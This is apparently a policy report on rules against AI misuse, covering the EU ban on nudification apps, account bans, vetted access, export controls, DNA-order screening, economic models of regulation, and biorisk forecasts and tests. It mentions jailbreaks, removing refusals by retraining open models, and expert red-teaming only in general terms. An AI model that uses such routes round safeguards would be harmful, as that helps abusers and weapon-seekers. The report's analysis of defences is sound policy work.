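The ban covers "nudification" apps, which edit photographs to make people appear naked, and general-purpose systems with weak safeguards. A company breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the banned material without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct known misuse.

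The legislators listed safeguards including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and answers, usage restrictions and abuse detection. A safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or makes it sufficiently unlikely. The company has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get round it, such as well-known jailbreaks. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises makers of image, video and audio models to prioritize filtering training data and using classifiers, programs that sort requests and answers into allowed and forbidden.

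The law sets no maximum failure rate. Because it refers to the state of the art, a filter that was good enough in December 2026 could fall short once competitors have better ones. The Commission's draft guidelines may make the test more concrete. The Brussels Times reports that they are open for comment until 8 January 2027, which leaves companies without final guidance for at least the first five weeks of the ban.

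The definition also excludes cartoons, edits that expose no more of the body than the original did, and realistic pictures of a partly undressed person whose intimate parts are covered. Victims would find some of these images degrading. Coverage of the ban has cited fake pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie as a reason for it. A tool that could make only pictures like those would probably be legal under Article 5.

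The AI Office alone supervises AI systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises, examine data, restrict or recall a system, and charge an offender for the cost of the investigation. National authorities supervise most other companies, probably including most makers of nudification apps. If a national authority suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of breaking the rules, it can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months. Victims can also sue companies.

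Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine for a large company is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while for a small company it is the lower of the two. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million could therefore owe at most 7% of it, or €140,000. An order to leave the market is a greater threat to such a company, but only if the authorities can find it.

Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), a gaming site's summary of other outlets' reporting, relays a warning from Tech Policy Press that many national authorities may lack the legal powers to enforce the ban. It also cites Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, who objects that victims will have to prove they are identifiable in the image. The ban is only days old, so there is no enforcement record to judge these concerns by.

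The Commission seems to have expected that the app makers would be hard to reach directly. On the day the ban began to apply, it used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they stop nudification apps from spreading. Four large services with offices in the EU are much easier to supervise than hundreds of small apps.

Article 5 also forbids deployers from using a system to make such imagery, but the Act defines a deployer as someone using AI in a professional context. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is not a deployer, so only criminal law and the service's terms apply.

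### People who use a model

#### Usage policies

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies forbid help with weapons, malicious hacking, fraud and sexual images made without consent. Enforcement usually starts with software that scans requests and answers for possible violations. Employees then review some flagged cases, and the company can warn the customer, block certain features or close the account. In serious cases it may tell the police.

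Unlike a court, a developer can ban an account within minutes and on suspicion alone, and the ban takes effect in any country. A hacker whose government would never extradite him can still lose his account on the day a reviewer notices him.

But closing an account is a light sanction, because the person may open another under a different name or switch to a competitor. Developers publish counts of the accounts they close, but some search harder for misuse than others. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, because a company can't investigate conversations that it has promised a business customer not to keep. A developer that enforces its rules strictly loses customers, and no outside body checks whether enforcement is too lax.

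Under the EU's imagery ban, a company that has a policy against sexual deepfakes but never enforces it risks a fine, because the safeguards legislators expect include usage restrictions and abuse detection. No law described so far imposes a comparable duty to police customers who might misuse AI for weapons or hacking.

#### Criminal law

Most harmful uses of AI were already crimes before AI could help with them. Executive Order 14409, best known for its voluntary testing scheme, also directs the Justice Department to prioritise AI-aided offences under three existing statutes. The Congressional Research Service lists them as sections 1028 (fraudulent identity documents), 1030 (breaking into computers) and 1343 (wire fraud, meaning fraud by electronic communication) of the federal criminal code. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison.

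The order creates no new crime. Prosecutors don't need to prove that a defendant used AI, which helps because investigators often can't tell. The order also sets no deadline for this task, so outsiders will find it hard to know whether prosecutors have changed their priorities. Even vigorous prosecution mostly comes after the harm is done, and it deters only people who think the police could identify and arrest them.

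Sexual imagery is the exception, because legislators have written new offences for it with AI in mind. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or AI-made intimate images of a person without their consent, or to threaten to do so. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. The act does not make it a crime to create a fake nude of an adult and keep it.

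The law in England and Wales covers the creation of sexual deepfakes as well as their sharing. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share one without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to do so, and these offences came into force in February 2026. A ban on creation lets police act before an image spreads, but they will seldom learn of an unshared image unless the service that made it tells them. In the EU, a 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes, which will fill part of the gap that Article 5 leaves for private individuals.

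### Control of access

#### Identity checks and vetted users

Account bans work better if the banned person can't return under a new name. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface, and one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused service to companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China.

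An identity check establishes who someone is but reveals little about their intentions. A stolen document or a front company may defeat it. It mainly makes a second attempt harder and gives investigators a name.

Developers have gone further with hacking abilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do, by choosing who gets access. A filter has trouble telling from the wording of a request whether it came from a bank or a thief, but a developer can give the bank access first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to the members of Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

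The same model can then have more than one version. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted. Similarly, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI plans to give vetted defenders less restrictive safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

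Vetted access is probably developers' most precise tool against misuse, because it separates users by who they are and what they are responsible for. But it concentrates power, since the developer decides which defenders get access, and those it rejects have no right to reasons or an appeal. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software is less likely to be approved than a large technology company. Each approved user also gives attackers another way in, because stealing that user's login may be easier than defeating the developer's own security.

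#### Export controls

The American government can also use export controls to decide who gets access. These rules require a licence before sensitive technology goes to a foreign country or person, and were mostly written for goods such as chips and aircraft parts. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to apply them to frontier models in general by requiring a licence to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

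In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive to Anthropic that was, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. It covered people inside the country under the "deemed export" doctrine, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it to that person's country.

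The directive therefore affected Anthropic's customers as well. An American company may have built a model into its sales software or coding tools, which foreign employees or contractors then use without choosing a model. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find every place where their systems call a controlled model, including indirect calls by automated agents, work out which foreign nationals could reach it, and keep records of when they stopped. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

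Export controls have legal force. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and the government can apply the controls to another model without a new statute. But the controls are much less suited to preventing misuse, because nationality is a poor guide to intent. A directive of this kind would cut off a security team at a British hospital but not an American criminal. Anthropic also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, which left it little to correct or contest.

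### Materials outside the model

Someone who learns from a model how to build a virus still has to make it. Many laboratories order the DNA they need from companies that make it to specification. Screening these orders could stop an attacker whichever model they used, including an open-weight one, which makes it an attractive second line of defence.

Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes from inside the industry how suppliers screen orders. A supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Many large suppliers follow a common procedure that they drew up themselves. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer.

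AI also makes screening sequences against a database less reliable. Gammack warns that a model could redesign a dangerous sequence so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles anything in the database, or help split a design into parts that each look harmless. Compulsory screening would not solve this problem unless the screening also improved.

#### The United States

The federal government first used research funding to encourage screening of synthetic DNA orders. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, the framework required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. It came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

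NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out how the new policy works:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.
- A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
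- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, must test the screening software instead of taking suppliers' word that it works.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its law against defrauding public programmes. These penalties give universities a strong incentive to police their own laboratories.

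The screening requirements don't apply to buyers who take no federal money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and a lone attacker would probably be one of these buyers. NTI thinks suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen all of them, but they don't have to, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

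Biologists who spoke to the journal *Science* welcomed the policy but pointed to more gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays the *Science* report in Chinese. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that orders below the 50-nucleotide limit escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University was concerned about machines that laboratories already own, because the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. She added that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work on a short deadline. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funds.

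A law could cover private buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced by the Republican senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, that would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers. The House has a similar bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two early in 2027. California's legislature has considered its own version, AB 1864. Gammack supports it but warns that buyers could easily get around rules that differ from state to state.

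The proposal has unusually broad support. FAI, a think tank, helped organise an open letter to Congress in favour of it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The signatories want uniform rules for every manufacturer and records that would let investigators trace an order, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Responsible suppliers would gain from a law that made competitors bear the same costs. AI companies would also benefit, since each safeguard outside the model lets them rely somewhat less on the safeguards inside it. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, and the DNA suppliers are asking for a burden that they would bear themselves.

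#### Britain and the European Union

Britain published guidance in 2024 but imposes no legal duty. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering new legislation on biological weapons or an amendment to existing law. Either could require suppliers to verify that customers are legitimate and report suspicious orders to the authorities.

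The EU is further along. The European Commission has included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, according to a January briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

### Official guidance on misuse: AI 800-1

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) is the main US government guide for developers on good practice across all of these measures. It came from the institute that is now CAISI. "Dual-use foundation model" was the Biden administration's term for roughly what this report calls a frontier model.

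The first draft, of July 2024, set seven objectives. A developer should:

1. anticipate how people might misuse a planned model;
2. plan how to manage that risk;
3. protect the model from theft;
4. measure the risk;
5. make sure that it has managed the risk before release;
6. look for misuse after release and respond to it;
7. be open about what it has done.

Looking for misuse after release can also show what a developer's tests missed. A second draft, in January 2025, added advice on biological, chemical and cyber risks and on open models. It also recommended judging a model by the risk it adds beyond existing tools, much as uplift studies do.

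AI 800-1 is voluntary, and no agency checks whether developers follow it. NIST took comments on the second draft until March 2025, shortly after the change of administration, and does not appear to have published a final version. Developers can still use the draft, but a court or an auditor would have less reason to treat it as the accepted standard than if NIST had finished it.

### Open-weight models

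Usage policies, account bans and vetted access do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, because the developer sees no requests and has no accounts to close. Users can also retrain a downloaded copy to remove its refusals. Some open-weight developers attach a usage policy to the licence, as Meta did with its Llama models, but they can enforce it only if they learn of a violation and can sue the violator.

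Export controls are also poorly suited to open-weight models. American export law generally does not cover published information, and the Biden administration's January 2025 rule exempted open-weight models. A licence requirement would make little sense for a file that anyone in the world can already download.

The EU's imagery ban applies to companies that release open-weight systems, but with allowances. The test under Article 5 is what a system can do without significant technical modification, so a developer that releases a model with sound safeguards may not be liable if someone else makes the effort to remove them. After a report of misuse, the developer's corrective measures need only be reasonable given how it released the system, which in practice may mean only publishing a safer version.

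Liability may then pass to whoever adapts the model. The National Law Review notes that a company can become the legal provider of a system by retraining an open-source model for its own purpose or selling it under its own name. A firm that turned an open image model into a nudification app would be liable for the app. In practice, Article 5 does not reach someone who uploads such a model anonymously or uses one privately at home, and the police have to find that person by ordinary means.

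### Misuse across borders

Article 2 of the AI Act applies the bans in Article 5, like the Act's testing duties, to companies based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's edition of the amended text). A large American developer will comply because it has European customers and offices to lose. An anonymous website with servers elsewhere lacks that incentive, and authorities could fine it without ever collecting the money. Removing it from app stores and search engines is more promising, but users who already know the address could still visit it.

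Criminal law is more tied to territory than developers' own rules are. In cross-border cases, police need evidence from foreign companies and cooperation from foreign governments, and some states, including Russia and China, don't extradite their own citizens. A developer can close a suspect's account without asking any government, but the suspect can then switch to a capable Chinese model, possibly a downloadable one.

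DNA screening has a similar problem, because a buyer can order from a supplier in a country with weaker rules. The Straits Times notes that British regulation will have limited effect unless other major centres of DNA manufacturing also act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could spread screening abroad without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to the American market. This would not affect suppliers that sell only elsewhere.

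## What economic models and expert forecasts predict

Researchers cannot tell which type of rule works better by counting harms, because the rules now in force are too new and the worst harms too rare. Economists have instead modelled how a self-interested developer would respond to different rules, and forecasters have asked experts how much they expect particular measures to help.

### Testing with a veto compared with liability

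*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), an economics preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, compares compulsory testing with making developers pay for the harm they cause. It describes a single developer that has built an AI model and can either release it to everyone at once or run a beta test with a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to produce information about harm. In a second period, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the model to everyone or withdraw it.

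Harm falls on every household, including those that never use the model, and it grows with the number of users. Let *u* be the model's value to one user, *N* the number of households, and *e* the expected harm to each household from one more user. Society gains from a release only if *u* is greater than about *N* × *e*. The developer charges each user *u* and bears at most one household's share of the harm, so it releases the model whenever *u* is greater than *e*. With millions of households, the developer would release many models that do more harm than good.

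The standard remedy in economics is to make developers pay for the harm their AI systems cause. In the economic model, this works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that developers are more optimistic than the regulator, and that the regulator can't see how optimistic they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that each user values an AI system at $100 and the regulator expects each user to cause $200 of harm. A developer that expects only $50 of harm will release the system because it expects to keep $50 per user after paying for the harm, and if it is wrong, it will find out only after the harm has happened.

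An advance tax set at the regulator's estimate of $200 would stop that release, but beta tests would still be the wrong size. An optimistic developer thinks a test will probably end in a profitable release, so it wants more users in the test than the regulator does. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but if asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

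A cap on the number of test users avoids this problem. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants at least as many test users as the cap allows and tests at the cap. The regulator then approves or blocks full release based on the results. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this two-stage rule gives the best achievable outcome, even though the regulator never learns what developers believe.

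The rule also works when a company cannot pay for all the damage it causes. If payments are limited to a developer's sales revenue, liability fails even when everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer pays nothing for harm beyond that limit. This may be a more serious problem than optimism for the catastrophes that frontier laws target, since no AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Insurance may not fill the gap either, because major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, according to the paper.

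Other scholars would rely mainly on liability. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) object to the EU's use of product-safety principles to prevent certain harms in advance. They want the law to divide liability carefully between AI developers and deployers. An advantage of liability is that people can sue over harms nobody foresaw. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that it works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides disagree little, and courts can trace damage to a particular model. The last condition rarely holds for misuse, because AI's part in an attack is often hidden.

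One reason for caution about the two-stage result is that the same economists reached a different conclusion three years earlier. In the first version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. Kellogg Insight's summary of that version for general readers, *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, lists bans on "risky" applications among the measures unlikely to be enough on their own. The later version ties approval to the test results, and its recommended policy no longer includes liability.

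The economic model also doesn't account for criminals. It assumes that harm rises with the number of users, which suits problems such as political polarisation better than weapons. Watching vetted defenders use Mythos in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a real example of a beta test, would reveal little about what a criminal group would do with it. So the result can't be used to rank a testing standard against a rule about who may use an AI model.

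The two-stage rule also assumes that the developer can withdraw the AI model. If it can't, as with an open-weight model, a trial release has no value in the economic model, and the regulator should decide whether to allow release based on what it already knows. The developer could still run a trial behind its own interface before publishing the weights.

The result supports combining testing with a veto, but most existing laws require only testing. The EU's power to order a model off the market comes closest to a veto.

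The regulator's veto affects the quality of testing as well as the final decision. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why, using earlier models of drug approval. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company itself would need, so the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they have a reason to keep the regulator's goodwill for the next application. AI developers replace their products faster than drug companies do, so this incentive could be even stronger for them.

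### The incentive to cut corners

Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model has one developer, so it leaves out competition, which many supporters of mandatory rules regard as the main problem. These supporters argue that developers face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equal developers can each spend three months testing a new AI model or release it now without testing. The invented profits below illustrate the dilemma.

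| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A skips** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Company A earns four more by skipping testing, whether or not company B tests, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had tested. The public is also left with two untested models. Even if both companies would prefer that everyone test, a voluntary standard would collapse because a company that followed it alone would earn less than if it also skipped.

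A penalty larger than 4 for skipping solves the problem and leaves the companies better off. In practice, the fine has to exceed what a company gains by releasing early. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue, even for the smallest company subject to all of the state's requirements. The EU's maximum for a large company is about 11 days' revenue. A lead of several weeks over a competitor could be worth more than either fine, so the EU's power to withdraw a model from the market is probably a stronger deterrent than its fines.

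The game is simpler than the real industry. The two companies choose once, while real developers release several models a year and can respond to their competitors' previous choices. Some customers, such as banks, will pay for a carefully tested model. Developers have also done things that the game predicts they wouldn't, such as adding safeguards in 2025 for dangers that their tests had not confirmed. The argument is better at explaining why voluntary standards might weaken as competition gets tougher than at showing that they never work.

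A national mandate leaves the same dilemma between countries. American developers that must wait 30 days may lose customers to Chinese ones that don't, which gives each government a reason to keep its rules light. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Lian and Schaab on such competition between regulators but analyze only a single country themselves.

### The risk of fixing immature tests in law

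The main reply to the racing argument is that an early mandate can write bad tests into law. Companies then work to pass the tests instead of reducing the danger, a pass reassures people who should still be worried, and legislators take years to correct the mistake.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs, many of which are missing for AI. A drug is a definite molecule, while developers and customers keep altering a model and connecting it to other software. Regulators also know roughly what can go wrong with a drug. Liver damage, for instance, has established measurements and occurs often enough in trials for statistics to detect it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, and some of the most feared ones have never happened. The regulator must also be able to see that a test has taken place, which is easier with clinical trials in hospitals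 than with experiments on a company's own computers.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that this difficulty does not arise. In their model, a test may produce no information, but any information it does produce is public and reduces uncertainty. A regulator that relied on a misleading test would sometimes approve the wrong AI models, which would weaken the case for the two-stage rule.

The objection has less force against a bill such as the American AI Security Act, which leaves the choice of tests to the regulator. Supporters of early mandates also argue that demand from a regulator improves the science of testing. The history of drug approval only partly supports this. Carpenter and Ezell note that the American drug regulator influenced testing practice but also took much of it from elsewhere, including cancer research at the National Cancer Institute. A mandate may therefore need to come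 with public funding for research on testing. Even then, neither side has an answer if no good test exists when a dangerous model is ready for release.

### A worked example

A written rule prevents harm only if several later steps succeed. This example uses invented numbers only to show how the steps combine.

Suppose that misuse of AI causes 100 units of harm a year. Of this, 70% passes through models that a misuse-prevention rule covers, and 80% of developers comply with the rule. Their safeguards stop 90% of harmful attempts, but half of the people they stop get the same help elsewhere. The harm avoided is:

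100 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 25.2 units

A rule whose safeguards work nine times out of ten therefore prevents about a quarter of the harm.

Now take a testing standard for the same models. It avoids harm only if the test detects the danger, which happens 60% of the time, and the developer acts on the result by adding the same safeguards, which happens 50% of the time:

100 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9.45 units

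This assumes that every covered developer runs the test. If only 80% did, the figure would be about 7.6.

Because the factors multiply, a 10% improvement in any of them raises the result by 10%, but some have more room to improve than others. The table shows the result if one factor becomes perfect and the rest stay the same.

| Factor made perfect | Misuse rule (now 25.2) | Testing standard (now 9.45) |
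|---|---|---|
| All harm passes through covered models | 36.0 | 13.5 |
| All developers comply with the misuse rule | 31.5 | – |
| The test always detects the danger | – | 15.75 |
| Developers always act on the result | – | 18.9 |
| Safeguards stop every attempt | 28.0 | 10.5 |
| Nobody goes elsewhere | 50.4 | 18.9 |

Perfect safeguards would add less than three units to the misuse rule's effect, while ending displacement would double it. For the testing standard, making developers act on test results would help as much as ending displacement. Better filters would be the least useful improvement to either policy, although developers have the most direct control over them.

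In practice, coverage also affects displacement, because people who are blocked have fewer places to go when a rule covers more models. Raising coverage from 70% to 85% and cutting displacement from 50% to 25% would together avoid 45.9 units, far more than raising coverage alone. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how rules treat open-weight models.

The example assumes that all attempts are equally harmful. This overstates the benefit of safeguards if, as is likely, the people who get past a filter are more skilled and determined than average. If the 10% of attempts that succeed accounted for half of the harm, the misuse rule would avoid only 14 units.

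The example is unfair to testing in one respect, because the standard can lead only to the same safeguards the misuse rule requires and so could never do better than a misuse rule that everyone obeyed. A real test may find a danger that no rule anticipated, or show that a model is harmless and spare its users the inconvenience of a filter. The example measures avoided harm and leaves out those benefits.

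The effects of the two rules can't simply be added together. With both in place, testing could help only with the 14 units that pass through developers who ignore the misuse rule. It would avoid 1.9 more units, for a total of about 27 instead of nearly 35. Companies that ignore one rule are also unlikely to be diligent about the other. The real factors, including displacement, have to be estimated from experiments and records of misuse.

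### Forecasts of biological risk

The most detailed attempt to quantify the benefit of safeguards is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI gained certain abilities and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

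The median expert's answers were as follows, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

| Scenario | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
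| The same, with model safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

On these figures, the precautions remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. But forecasters had to assume demanding precautions, with frontier models both closed and protected against jailbreaks, and major economies requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. No law in force goes that far on either point. In the terms of the worked example, closing the models removes one of the main routes for displacement, and DNA screening adds a check outside the model. The 0.4% applies to the two measures together, so a government can't tell from it how much either would achieve alone.

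Most of the forecasters wrongly thought that AI would not match the virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test on OpenAI's o3 and found that the model had matched the virologists by April 2025.

Later evidence showed forecasts erring in the other direction. In mid-2025 the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

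| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although there were only 17 of them. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, even though the best models at the time could already match virologists on a written test. Passing that test was therefore probably a weaker sign of danger than the 1.5% forecast implied. Experts had underestimated what models could do on written tests and overestimated how much this would help a beginner in the laboratory.

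After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, with 25% of novices succeeding instead of 5%. Model safeguards could remove at most the part of the risk that AI adds. The estimates cover accidental releases as well as attacks, and a chatbot's refusals would do little to prevent a leak from an established laboratory.

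Righetti (2025) reached a similar result by a different method in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He multiplied a chain of factors, as in the worked example, but used estimates instead of invented numbers. He started with the number of people at various levels of training and estimated how many could make a virus, how many of those would escape detection, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would cause an epidemic. He then estimated the effect of AI enabling another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza and also helping attackers plan. Without further precautions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

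The uncertainty in Righetti's estimates is larger than the increase in risk he predicts. His range for the present risk is 0.02% to 1.4%, and the upper end is above his central estimate for a world with dangerous AI. He estimates that a fraction of a person per million would try, based on very few cases. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave similar but slightly lower figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the two studies are not fully independent.

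Forecasters disagree just as widely with one another. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of them put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Righetti points out that two scholars who used similar models of nuclear terrorism also came to very different conclusions.

Such estimates help identify the source of a disagreement. If two experts differ 200-fold, mostly because they disagree about how many people would ever try, another test of AI's biological knowledge won't settle the matter. The estimates can also show which precautions informed people expect to complement each other. They can't show that a safeguard works, and 2028 will almost certainly pass without such an epidemic whether the forecasts were right or wrong. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research available to forecasters at the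 time and found it nascent, often speculative and limited in its methods, which asking more people doesn't fix.

### Measures that experts favour

Experts also say which measures they would choose, but these opinions are even weaker evidence of the measures' effects. At a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), an American science-policy group, specialists in AI and biology favoured layers of defence, including safeguards and access controls on AI models and screening of DNA orders. Many were confident that such measures could reduce risk now. Participants also said that gaps in biological data and the importance of hands-on skill made it hard to measure how much AI helps, or to track whether precautions keep working.

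The discussion was not a poll of the field, and people who attend a discussion on AI and biological risk are likely to take that risk seriously already. Leading AI researchers disagree even about whether AI's dangers are serious. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about those dangers, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who consider such fears overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Among developers, Sam Altman has said that the risks are real and that the only way to deal with them properly is to "ship product and learn".

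## Experiments on whether tests detect dangerous abilities

The 60% detection rate in the worked example was an assumption. Nobody can measure the real rate directly, because that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. Researchers have instead run different kinds of tests on similar models to see whether the results agree. They have done this most in biology, where the results disagree.

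### How the tests work

The three main methods are automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials.

Specialists build an automated test by writing questions with answers they can check, such as why a particular experiment failed. Software gives the model the questions, scores its answers, and compares the score with that of human experts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) describes two well-known examples. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, and LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks such as reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences. Some newer tests give the model a job instead of a question. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents do biological work that also requires programming, and the leading models match or beat human experts. In a check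 in a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA.

Building the test accounts for most of the expense. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Developers can then rerun the test on every new model. But models often outscore human experts within months, and the test can then no longer rule out danger. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about the latest models, though the hardest ones still do.

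In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers who ask the model for help with a dangerous project, follow up on weak answers, and judge whether the help would work. The model's safeguards should be off, since whether they hold is a separate question. Red-teaming can uncover abilities that question-writers did not think to test. For example, Zhang reports that red-teaming of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 suggested it could speed up research but not produce truly new insights. The method mainly requires the time of a few highly qualified people, and the findings depend on who they are and what resources they have. If two teams disagree about a model, they have no comparison group to settle the matter.

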